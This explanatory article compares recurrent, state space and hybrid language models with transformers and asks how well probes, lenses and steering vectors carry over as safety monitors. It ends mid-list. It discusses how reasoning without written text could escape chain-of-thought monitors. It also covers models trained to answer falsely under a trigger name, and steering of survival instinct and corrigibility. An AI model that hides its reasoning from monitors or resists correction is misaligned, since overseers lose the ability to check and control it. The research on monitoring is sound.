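# Whether transformer interpretability and monitoring tools transfer to recurrent and state space models

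## How transformers and recurrent models carry information

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Since about 2018 nearly all large language models have been transformers, a design in which each token has direct access to every token before it. Recurrent networks, an older design, process the text one token at a time and update a fixed-size memory at each step. They fell out of favour for language when transformers arrived, but came back around 2023 with models such as Mamba and RWKV. Recurrent layers now make up most of the layers in several open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Those models are mostly hybrids, which combine recurrent and transformer layers.

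Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal computations. One hoped-for use is safety monitoring, which would detect deception or a dangerous request from the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) when the text alone doesn't reveal it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers developed and tested interpretability methods predominantly on transformers. It lists basic questions about recurrent models as unanswered, including how the recurrent memory stores information and how to trace a cause through a series of updates. Which tools should transfer depends on how each kind of model moves information.

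### Up the layers and across the tokens

For every token position, a transformer keeps a vector, typically of some thousands of numbers. This is the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token, and each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back:

h_(l+1) = h_l + F_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the vector on arrival at layer l and F_l is whatever that layer computes. A layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative, but it has no other way to delete anything. The stream at any depth is therefore the embedding plus the sum of all layer outputs so far, and Barez and colleagues call this view central to the field, because it lets researchers split a computation into the contributions of separate components. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each layer reads it. For a fixed input that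 step is close to a plain multiplication.)

The layers come in two kinds. A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each position separately and seems to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. Attention moves information between positions. At each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value, each a linear function of the residual stream. It compares the current token's query with the keys of this and all earlier tokens, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values multiplied by those weights. If the weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head's output is 0.7 of the first value plus 0.2 of the second plus 0.1 of the third, and anyone can see from the weights which token supplied most of it.

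The keys and values of old tokens do not change as the text grows, so the model stores them in the KV cache. The cache holds a separate entry for each token in each attention layer, so it grows with every token. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) describes attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. The work of comparing every token with every earlier one grows with the square of the text's length.

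With the residual stream in place, the standard tools and terms of interpretability are quick to define:

- A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations, for instance whether a statement is true.
- A steering vector is a direction that they add to the activations to push the model towards or away from a behaviour.
- Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with that of another run, to see what it causes.
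- A circuit is the set of model components that together carry out a given computation.
- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary of features.

### The linear update

A classic recurrent network has no cache. It has a state vector, the recurrent state, and an update such as

h_t = tanh(W h_(t-1) + U x_t)

where t now counts tokens, x_t is the layer's input at token t, W and U are learned matrices, and tanh squashes every number into the range between −1 and 1. (The letter h has changed its meaning here, from residual stream to recurrent state. The literature uses it for both.) The squashing makes training slow. To find the state at token 1,000 the hardware must first find the state at token 999, and so on back to the start, while the parallel processors that make transformers cheap to train stand idle.

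State space models, or SSMs, take the squashing out of the update:

h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

A_t sets how much of the old state survives, B_t how the new input enters, and C_t how the layer reads its output y_t from the state. A state of a single number shows the mechanism. Let it start at 0, let the inputs be 2, 0 and 1, let the keep factors A_t be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, and let the write factor B_t be 1 throughout:

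- After token 1 the state is 0.9 × 0 + 2 = 2.
- After token 2 it is 0.9 × 2 + 0 = 1.8.
- After token 3 it is 0.5 × 1.8 + 1 = 1.9.

Linear updates are faster to compute because they can be combined in advance. In this example, the updates for tokens 2 and 3 combine into "multiply by 0.45 and add 1", which the hardware can work out before the state they will act on is available. Applying this combined update to 2 gives 1.9 again. A tanh between the two updates would prevent them from being combined this way. *Transformers are SSMs* (Dao and Gu, 2024) accordingly treats SSMs as recurrent networks that don't have to be computed step by step, because they are linear.

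This example also shows the difficulty for interpretability. The inputs 2, 0 and 1 produced a state of 1.9, but a single input of 1.9 would have left the same state, so the inputs can't be identified from the state alone. The first token accounts for 0.9 of the state, and recovering that share requires multiplying out the keep factors of the tokens in between. Methods for tracing outputs back to earlier tokens start with this calculation.

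### Mamba and its step size

In SSMs before Mamba, the update was the same at every token, so the model could not selectively store a name and skip a filler word. Gu and Dao tested this with a task in which the model has to copy tokens scattered at random intervals among irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 18.3% with a fixed update and 97.0% when the same architecture used an update that depends on the input.

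Mamba gets this dependence mainly from one quantity, the step size, written Δ (delta), which each layer computes afresh from its current input. The layer also computes B_t and C_t from the input. The matrix A itself is a fixed parameter and acts only together with the step size, through the keep factor exp(ΔA). In the simplest case, with one number as the state, A = −1 and B = 1, Gu and Dao show that the update becomes

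h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t-1) + g_t x_t

where g_t lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the step size. A large step size wipes the state and takes in the new token; a small one preserves the state and ignores the token. Keeping and writing are now two sides of one gate, which they were not in the example above. If g_t is 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the keep factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 as before, but the states come out as 0.2, 0.18 and 0.59. The first token's share of the final state drops from 47% to about 15%, because the gate that preserved the (empty) state at token 1 also shut most of the 2 out. The step size is thus a natural thing for an interpretability researcher to record: one number that says how strongly a token wrote.

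Mamba's state update is linear in the old state, but the whole model is as nonlinear as any other. The step size is a nonlinear function of the input, which comes from lower layers that have already mixed in earlier tokens.

Mamba computes a separate step size for each channel (each number in the layer's input vector), and each channel has its own small state. Dao and Gu's Mamba-2 groups channels into heads, usually of 64 or 128, and all channels in a head share one step size and one keep factor. Dao and Gu acknowledge that this slightly reduces expressive power, but the computation runs 2 to 8 times faster and can use a much larger state. They also prove that the simplified recurrence is exactly equivalent to a form of attention without the softmax (the function that makes the weights sum to 1), with C_t acting as the query, B_t as the key and x_t as the value. Much of the later work on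 interpreting recurrent layers with transformer methods relies on this equivalence.

The recurrence is only one part of what engineers call a Mamba block. Step by step, the block does the following:

1. Two linear projections take the input from the residual stream and widen it, typically to twice its size, into two branches, x and z.
2. A short convolution blends each channel of x with its own values at the last few tokens.
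3. From the blended x the block computes the step size, B_t and C_t, and runs the recurrence, which goes by the name of the scan.
4. The block multiplies the scan's output by a nonlinear function of z. This is the output gate.
5. A final projection brings the result back to the width of the residual stream and adds it there.

Mamba-2 instead computes the step size, B_t and C_t directly from the block's input, and adds a normalisation before the last projection.

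Two features of the Mamba block make transformer tools harder to apply. First, it has no separate MLP. The Gradient's *Mamba Explained* divides the work of any such architecture into communication between tokens, which attention handles in a transformer, and computation within a token, which MLPs handle. A Mamba block does both at once, and two Mamba blocks match one attention layer plus one MLP in parameter count. A method that looks for facts in the MLPs therefore has no obvious component to examine. Second, the block carries information between tokens through both a convolution and a scan, so *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2025) lists two state tensors for each block. Intervening on the scan's state alone still lets information pass through the convolution.

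### RWKV and the erase-then-write rule

RWKV (receptance-weighted key value) stays closer to the transformer's layout. Each layer has a time-mixing module, which carries information between tokens, and a channel-mixing module, which does roughly what an MLP does. *HFRWKV* (2026), a paper on hardware for these models, describes each module as having its own normalisation and residual connection. In the early versions, time mixing computes a weighted average of past values. *RWKVQuant* (2025) gives the weight of the token at position i as exp(k_i − (t − 1 − i)w). A token's weight increases with its key k_i and decays with its distance from the current position t, at a learned rate w. The current token gets a separate bonus. Before this averaging, a step called token shift blends each token's input with the previous token's, which gives information a second, short-range route between tokens,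 like Mamba's convolution.

From version 5 on, RWKV's state is a matrix, as in Mamba-2, and a matrix can serve as a rough lookup table. To store a value v under a key k, the layer adds the matrix v kᵀ to its state S. To look up a value, it multiplies the state by a query q. If the state holds only this pair, k has length 1, and q equals k, the result is v. If the state also holds a second pair whose key overlaps the first, say with an inner product of 0.3, looking up the first key returns its own value plus 0.3 times the second value. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, point out that a state can hold only as many cleanly separated pairs as its keys have dimensions, and that a longer text makes collisions inevitable.

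Mamba-2 copes by letting everything fade at the same rate. To forget one pair, it has to forget all of them equally. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues propose as the remedy, first erases and then writes:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

The layer shrinks the whole state by a factor α_t, looks up the value stored under the new token's key k_t, removes a fraction β_t of it, and adds the same fraction of the new value. I is the identity matrix, and multiplying by it changes nothing. Suppose the state holds the value 5 under a key of length 1, and a new token brings the value 3 under the same key, with α_t = 1. An update that only adds would leave 8. The new rule leaves 3 if β_t = 1 and 4 if β_t = 0.5, and values under keys at right angles to this one don't change.

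Changing the rule for editing the state affects what the models can retrieve. Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters and tested whether they could retrieve a pass-key from a text of about 8,000 tokens. Mamba-2 succeeded in 30.4% of cases, Gated DeltaNet in 91.8%, and DeltaNet, which erases and writes but has no overall decay, in 98.8%. On a harder version, with a number hidden in the text, Gated DeltaNet fell to 29.6% and Mamba-2 to 17.0%. A better editing rule evidently lets the state hold more usable information, but its capacity remains limited.

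Designers have kept changing the rule since. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, set several versions side by side, as do Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution*. In one notation, with Mamba-2's step size folded into v_t, they look like this:

| Layer | State update | What leaves the state at each token |
|---|---|---|
| Plain linear attention | S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ | Nothing |
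| Mamba-2 | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ | The same share of everything |
| DeltaNet | S_t = S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | Part of the old value under the current key |
| Gated DeltaNet | S_t = α_t S_(t-1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | A share of everything, and part of the old value under the current key |
| Kimi Delta Attention | S_t = S_(t-1) D_t (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ | As in Gated DeltaNet, but D_t gives each key channel its own rate of decay |
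| RWKV-7 | S_t = S_(t-1) (diag(w_t) − κ_t (a_t ⊙ κ_t)ᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ | A share that varies by channel, and content under a removal key κ_t that may differ from the key for writing |

Here diag(w_t) is a matrix with the decay rates w_t on its diagonal, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Gated DeltaNet-2 also uses separate per-channel gates for erasing and writing. Mamba-3, a recent successor to Mamba-2, keeps the fading state and never subtracts, but each update also brings in the previous token's value and rotates the keys. These differences complicate interpretability because a tool derived from one update formula needs a new derivation for the next, whereas attention has kept much the same form since 2017.

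According to figures in *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026), the state of one head in the smallest Qwen3.5 model, which uses Gated DeltaNet, is a 128-by-128 matrix, or 16,384 numbers. An attention head with keys and values of that width would add 256 numbers to its cache for each token, so its cache would be larger than the recurrent state after 64 tokens. The recurrent head has to compress anything beyond that point to fit it into the same matrix.

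### Hybrid models

Few developers of large models have given up attention entirely. Most keep a minority of attention layers for exact lookup and make the rest recurrent for efficiency. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) lists 24 recurrent layers and 8 attention layers for the 4-billion-parameter version, and 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers for NVIDIA's Nemotron-H at the same size, a ratio of six to one. AI21's Jamba, an early hybrid from 2024, has seven Mamba layers for each attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0 (2025) has nine Mamba-2 layers for each. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (2025) uses Kimi Delta Attention (see the table above) for its recurrent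 layers, with three for each attention layer. The Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon-H1 has no such ratio because it runs attention and an SSM side by side in every block.

A hybrid therefore has two stores of past information, a growing KV cache and a set of fixed-size recurrent states. Afendulev and colleagues find that exact retrieval relies on the cache, while the recurrent state carries the language and manner of the reply. The ratio of attention layers to recurrent layers is a rough measure of how much transformer tools could miss. A method that can read only attention layers covers a quarter of the layers that move information between tokens in Qwen3.5 and a seventh in Nemotron-H.

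### Three meanings of recurrence

So far, "recurrence" has meant recurrence over tokens, in which a layer passes a state from one token to the next. Two other designs are also called recurrent, and confusing the three can lead to mistakes in discussions of safety.

Recurrence over depth, or looping, means that the model runs the same layers several times on one token before it produces any text. A model with 30 layers that loops four times does 120 layers' worth of computation on each token. A looped model may still be entirely a transformer, with a KV cache and readable attention weights, but it can compute for longer between one written token and the next.

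The remaining design feeds hidden vectors back in place of text. An ordinary language model ends each step by picking a token, and the next step starts from that token's embedding. Picking a token discards nearly all the information in the final vector but leaves a word that a person can read. If the model instead uses the final vector itself as its next input, it keeps all of that information but produces no text for a person to read.

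Whether a model is recurrent over tokens and whether it can reason without writing are separate properties. A pure Mamba model is recurrent over tokens, but it still writes out any lengthy reasoning in words. A looped transformer has no recurrent state like Mamba's. How much reasoning a model can do without writing it down depends on its serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation steps it can take without passing through readable text.

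### What transformer tools take for granted

Most of the tools defined above, and most plans to monitor models with them, rely on some combination of four assumptions. Papers seldom state these assumptions because they are close enough to true for transformers.

1. The residual stream holds what matters. Probes, steering vectors and SAEs usually attach there. This assumption has a good start on recurrent models, because Mamba and RWKV also build their layers as additions to a residual stream; Paulo and colleagues note that one family of tools, which decodes a model's provisional predictions at each layer, depends conceptually on nothing else. The weak spot is the recurrent state. Content can enter it at one token and reappear in the residual stream only much later, when some query reads it out, and in between a probe on the stream may find no trace. The shapes differ as well. Young points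 out that an SAE for the residual stream has vectors in its dictionary, while the layer writes a matrix into its state, so that no entry of the dictionary can stand in for a write.

2. Flow between tokens can be read as token-to-token weights. An attention head computes such weights in the ordinary course of its work, and a researcher has only to save them. A recurrent layer runs without ever computing them. The correspondence that Dao and Gu prove means that one can reconstruct weights of this kind for Mamba-2, where a single keep factor per head multiplies up from token to token. In Gated DeltaNet each later token also erases along its own key, so the reconstruction has to carry whole matrices along.

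3. The past is stored item by item. In a KV cache the entry for the twelfth token stays put, and an experimenter can delete it or swap in another. A recurrent state has no twelfth entry. It has one running total, in which later tokens have shrunk, overwritten and blurred whatever the twelfth token contributed, and taking that contribution out again means accounting for every update since.

4. Long reasoning must be written down. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and so a fixed number of steps for each token. A computation that needs more steps in sequence has to go through tokens that the model writes and then reads back. This is the main reason to expect that monitors can learn something from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before its answer. Looping relaxes the limit, and fed-back vectors remove the need for text altogether. A linear state update of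 Mamba's kind is a less clear case: it does pass information along from token to token without words, but the shortcut that merged tokens 2 and 3 into a single instruction also shortens the chain of steps.

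## Reading predictions and knowledge from the residual stream

Like transformers, Mamba and RWKV have a residual stream, so tools that read only the stream, mainly probes and lenses, were the obvious ones to try first. A lens turns the vector at a middle layer into a provisional prediction of the next token.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A language model ends with a matrix called the unembedding, W_U, which turns the last vector in the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Every layer only adds to the stream, so one can write the final scores starting from the vector at any layer l:

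logits = Norm(h_l + F_l(h_l) + F_(l+1)(h_(l+1)) + …) W_U

Norm is the normalisation step, and the F terms are what the remaining layers will add. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, drops all of those terms:

LogitLens(h_l) = Norm(h_l) W_U

The result is the prediction that the model would make if it stopped at layer l. On GPT-2, these predictions approach the final one fairly steadily with depth. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) showed that the method is less dependable on other transformers. Dropping the later terms is harmless only if they average about zero. If layer 20 adds roughly the same vector for every token, all readings before layer 20 are off by that vector. Layers may also represent the same feature along different directions, so W_U, which is fitted to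 the last layer, decodes earlier layers incorrectly. On the transformer GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens was so consistently biased towards some words that its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens corrects both faults with a learned matrix A_l and a learned vector b_l for each layer:

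TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

Belrose and colleagues keep the model fixed and adjust A_l and b_l to bring the lens's predictions as close as possible to the model's final ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The target is the model's own output rather than the true next token, so training doesn't push the lens to learn information that the model lacks.

These formulas contain no attention term, so F_l can be an attention layer, a Mamba block or anything else that normalises its input and adds its output to the stream. The original 2017 transformer normalised after the addition, and it is unclear whether the lenses suit that design. In this respect, a modern recurrent model is a better candidate for the lenses than the original transformer.

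### Lenses on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for Mamba models with 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters and for a 3-billion-parameter RWKV-v4, and compared them with lenses for Pythia, a family of transformers. All these models were trained on the same text collection, the Pile, so differences in training data can't explain differences between the lenses. They measured each lens's perplexity, which is lower when the lens gives more probability to the token that actually follows. In the recurrent models, as in the transformers, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at each layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth.

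In Mamba's early layers, however, both lenses mostly return the token the model has just read. Paulo and colleagues trace this to tied embeddings, in which Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into scores. Each candidate token's score is therefore the inner product of the stream with that token's embedding. Before the first layer, the stream is just the input token's embedding, which usually has a larger inner product with itself than with any other embedding. As a result, the logit lens has much higher perplexity in Mamba's early layers than in RWKV-v4's, but the two converge in later layers.

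At every model size, even the tuned lens did somewhat worse on Mamba than on the other models at the same relative depth. Paulo and colleagues again suspect that tied embeddings are the cause, but they had no Mamba model with untied embeddings for comparison. The effect doesn't require recurrence, since Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens returns the input token in more than half the layers of the transformers BLOOM and OPT-125M.

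The lens could be useful for monitoring. Belrose and colleagues used its sequence of predictions across layers to detect prompt injections (instructions hidden in a model's input), often with near-perfect accuracy, but Paulo and colleagues didn't repeat that test on recurrent models. Like any tool that reads only the residual stream, the lens also misses information that a recurrent model's state stores for later use.

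### Models that answer falsely for Bob

A monitor would be more useful if it could tell that a model's answer is false when no human can check it. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge. Alex Mallen and Nora Belrose built a test for it on transformers in 2023, with "quirky" models that give wrong answers under a known condition, and Paulo and colleagues ran it on a recurrent model as follows:

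1. They took Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of about the same size that had learned from the same text collection, SlimPajama.
2. They fine-tuned copies of each model on eleven tasks with two possible answers, among them arithmetic, sentiment and science questions. If the prompt contained the name "Alice", the model learned to answer correctly. If it contained "Bob", the model learned to make systematic errors.
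3. They trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict the correct answer, using only easy questions in Alice prompts.
4. They applied these probes to hard questions in Bob prompts.

Step 4 changes the name and the difficulty together. This simulates the situation in which a monitor would be used, where people can label easy questions in honest contexts but have to trust the probe on the rest.

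The score is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The simplest probe, difference in means, subtracts the average activation for one answer from the average for the other and measures how far a new activation lies along that direction. The contrast-pair version of logistic regression uses pairs of activations from the same question with opposite answers. The last two methods in the table need no labels.

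| Probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, transformer | Anomaly, Mamba | Anomaly, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
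| Contrastive representation clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Two of these figures differ from the published summary, which lists 0.52 for the transformer on contrast pairs and 0.82 for Mamba's anomaly score with linear discriminant analysis. The figures used here, 0.71 and 0.79, are averages of the per-task results in the appendix of the paper's longer version, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024). The 0.52 is the transformer's score on the last task alone, so it looks like a copying error. A gap of 0.76 to 0.52 would be by far the largest between the architectures in the experiment, while 0.76 to 0.71 is in line with the other rows.

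Probes trained on Alice's easy questions recover the right answer from Mamba about as well as from the transformer, even when the model answers wrongly. I would not attribute Mamba's small lead to recurrence.

With difference in means, most of that lead comes from the science questions (0.91 against 0.67), and without them the two averages differ by less than 0.01. On modular addition and squaring, the probes performed close to chance for both architectures. The fine-tuned Mamba's answers to hard modular additions reached only 0.59 in Alice prompts, so there may have been little knowledge for the probes to find. Its answers on squaring reached 0.77, but the probes still failed to detect that knowledge.

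The anomaly columns come from a different use of the same probes. Paulo and colleagues joined the probe outputs from all layers into one vector x for each question, and computed the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors over easy Alice questions. They then scored each new question by its distance from that normal range:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A high score should flag a Bob prompt, even though the detector was trained without any. Mamba does slightly worse on average, but the difference is larger among the best results. With difference in means, the transformer's detector reached at least 0.99 on seven of the eleven tasks, while Mamba's best result on any task was 0.97. This is the least reassuring finding of the experiment, because an alarm that checks a very large number of harmless prompts needs results near 1.0 to keep false alarms rare. Comparing one pair of models isn't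 enough to tell whether the architecture is responsible.

### Board games as a test of world models

It is hard to be sure what a truth probe has found. A board game offers a cleaner test because the correct board state is known after every move. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from move sequences alone, and probes can recover the board from its activations. A move in Othello flips the opponent's discs, so a model has to do more than remember which squares have been used to track the board.

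*Othello Mamba*, by the programmer alxndrTL, is the recurrent counterpart. According to the show notes for an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, it had higher board accuracy than Othello-GPT and made better use of data. Its accuracy fell as a game went on, and it took longer to train than a transformer of the same size. The accuracy may have fallen because errors in tracking the flips accumulated. A shortage of memory seems an unlikely cause, since a board has only 64 squares with three possible values each.

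A probe's score for reading the board should be judged against what one could guess without tracking the game. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) retests Othello-GPT against this baseline. A linear probe scored 0.745 when it labelled squares as black, white or empty, which is lower than one can score from the placement of discs without working out any flips. The same kind of probe scored 0.986 when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. A comparison between Mamba and a transformer therefore needs to use the same labels and the same baseline for both models.

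HaileyStormC, in *Exploring Mamba's Capabilities with Chess*, trained a Mamba and a transformer with 50 million parameters each on the same chess games. Linear probes on the Mamba's layers predicted the material balance (the value of one side's pieces minus the other's) with high accuracy, but this balance contains far less information than the full position. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, trained models directly to output the complete position after every move. Recurrent models, including a Mamba-3, strongly outperformed a transformer at about 3 and 8 million parameters. Recurrent layers can evidently track an exact board when trained to, but these studies leave open whether they do so when trained only to predict moves.

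Even a perfect board probe would not show that the model uses the board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned sequence models on small invented datasets in which the label depended only on the state of the board. A model that relies on the board should then predict the same label for two move sequences that lead to the same position. The Othello models instead tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next. Similarly, the Alice and Bob probes show that the correct answer is available in the stream, but not what part it plays in the model's behaviour. Availability is enough for a monitor, as long as the answer can still be read from the stream in the situations that matter.

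### Longer contexts and the recurrent state

Paulo and colleagues probed only the residual stream of one recurrent model with 2.8 billion parameters. They suggested studying the recurrent state in future work. Later studies have extended the evidence to longer texts, larger models and the recurrent state itself.

Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Contextual Representation Flow in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, filled the context with documents or with pairs of random keys and values, and asked for one item. They trained linear probes on the stream at the last token to pick out the right item. Accuracy at the last layer, in per cent, fell much faster with length in the recurrent models:

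| Model | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B (transformer) | 95.9 | 72.3 | 60.9 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B (transformer) | 88.7 | 70.7 | 53.1 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 93.0 | 62.5 | 41.7 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 86.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |

The fall is partly due to longer texts containing more items to choose from. This affects all four models equally, so the comparison within each column is fair. Choosing a better layer does not close the gap. At 2,000 tokens, Pythia's best layer gives 76.3% and Mamba's gives 55.7%. The best layers also lie at different depths, around layer 10 of 32 in the transformers, between layers 4 and 14 of 64 in Mamba-2, and at layer 28 or later of 64 in Mamba. Moving a probe from one architecture to another therefore requires a new search for the best layer. The table suggests that monitoring that works on short prompts, such as those about Alice and Bob,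 may not work for a fact thousands of tokens back.

The missing information could be absent from the recurrent state, or present but not read out. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) examined the state in two Mamba-2 models, with 8 and 7.3 billion parameters. The prompts name a person and then list many people with their details, so each prompt identifies the entry to keep before the list begins. Adding the word "target" directly before the right entry more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long lists.

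For the state probes, each entry gave a person one of twenty professions. Yarden and colleagues saved the state at entries after the target and trained a linear probe for each layer to recover the target's profession. The probes did consistently better, and succeeded at earlier layers, when the prompt contained the extra word. So the failures arise largely when the model writes to its state, and a better tool for reading the state could not recover information that the model did not store.

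They also probed the stream at each entry to see whether that entry was the one the model should remember. With the extra word, probes could read the answer after one or two layers. Without it, probe accuracy levelled off only after nearly ten layers, and the step sizes, which control how strongly each token writes, reflected the answer only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter most for storage had already written. A probe on the stream can therefore detect that a token is relevant at a layer where the model is failing to store it.

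Reading the state takes a lot of compute. In the 8B model, each layer's state has 128 heads of 64 by 128 numbers, or about a million numbers, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. A linear probe for twenty professions therefore needs some 21 million weights per layer, and Yarden and colleagues used a second graphics processor just to train the probes. Both of their models are pure Mamba-2. The recurrent state may hold less of this kind of detail in a hybrid, where exact retrieval relies mostly on the attention layers' cache. A profession that the text states outright is also easier to detect than the target in the Bob experiment, where the probe had to find a correct answer that the model was not giving.

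## Steering behaviour, and where the refusal direction is read

Steering means changing a model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. Unlike a probe, it can show that a direction affects what the model does. It could also be used for safety, for instance to push a model towards refusal when a monitor flags a request.

### Contrastive activation addition

The standard method on transformers is contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). It starts from pairs of prompts that contain the same two-way question and end in different answer letters. In one such question, which Paulo and colleagues reprint, people tell the model that they would like it to use more slang and ask for its consent. Answer A gives consent and answer B withholds it. For a behaviour z, such as accepting changes of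 this kind, the steering vector at layer l is the difference between two average activations at the answer letter:

v_l = mean(h_l | answer shows z) − mean(h_l | answer does not show z)

To steer the model, the experimenter adds this vector to the residual stream with a multiplier α:

h_l′ = h_l + α v_l

A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative one pushes it away. An earlier method used the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Rimsky and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging this difference over hundreds of varied pairs, and they add the resulting vector at every position after the prompt.

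*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the method does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present. If two prompts have values of 1 and 4 along the steering direction, adding 3 takes them to 4 and 7. The same multiplier may then produce a normal answer to one prompt and an exaggerated answer to the other.

### Steering Mamba and RWKV

Neither formula involves attention, so Paulo and colleagues could apply the method unchanged to recurrent models. They fine-tuned Mamba 2.8B, the transformer BTLM-3B and RWKV-v5 7B on the same chat data, and used the existing chat version of Llama-2 7B as the larger transformer. They tested seven behaviours: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction), hallucination, preference for immediate reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

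In the smaller pair, steering shifted the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). Mamba also shifted somewhat less on many of the other behaviours. Sycophancy and refusal hardly responded. In the larger pair, RWKV-v5 again shifted less than the transformer, Llama-2, but positive and negative multipliers had consistent effects across its layers, while Llama-2's response did not grow smoothly with the multiplier.

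The method evidently works on both recurrent architectures, but the experiment can't show that recurrence weakens it. The figures of 0.15 and 0.2 are maximum effects on different behaviours, each measured at the layer where steering was strongest. RWKV-v5 and Llama-2 also differ in their training. The multipliers aren't comparable between models either, because Paulo and colleagues didn't normalise the steering vectors, whose lengths vary from model to model.

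### Steering through the recurrent state

A recurrent model offers a second place to intervene. Paulo and colleagues computed the same difference for the recurrent state s_l:

u_l = mean(s_l | answer shows z) − mean(s_l | answer does not show z)

Paulo and colleagues had expected the compressed state to make recurrent models easier to steer than transformers. Adding u_l changed the answers of both Mamba and RWKV-v5, and steering the state and the stream together usually had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone. But the joint effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and for survival instinct in Mamba, combining them slightly weakened the response. They suggest that steering the state directly adds little because each layer computes its state from the stream, so steering the stream already changes the state.

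A steering vector for the residual stream is added at every generated token, whereas a vector can be added to the state just once because the state carries it forward. Paulo and colleagues asked RWKV-v5 for a story about dogs and added a vector to the state at the last token before the reply. The vector was the difference between the states after "Use French" and "Write in English", multiplied by 0.5, and the model wrote the story in French. With a keep factor of 0.9, only about a third of the added vector would remain after ten tokens (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so the French already written probably helped keep the story in French. The example is hand-picked, but it fits Afendulev and colleagues' finding that the recurrent state in hybrid models also carries the model's persona.

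*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) steered models to report a target item in place of a source item by pushing both the stream and the state along the direction from source to target. This succeeded in 333 of 335 cases on Mamba-2 and in all 621 on Nemotron 3.5, while exchanging the two coordinates instead succeeded in 114 and 130. The effect also appeared when only the state was edited, so it doesn't depend on the push to the stream. On the transformer Pythia, which has only the stream to edit, 298 of 399 attempts succeeded. Newer methods edit single writes into the state.

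### Scaling a bottleneck in Mamba

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, use "steering" in another sense. They don't push the model towards a behaviour. They amplify activations at a point where, they argue, too much information has to pass through too few parameters. For a Mamba with 130 million parameters and 24 layers, they proceed as follows:

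1. They split each layer's parameters into sparsely used parts and measure the entropy of each layer, which is higher when the parts share the work more evenly. It peaks at layer 20, with 1.19 against 1.04 in layers 0 to 18.
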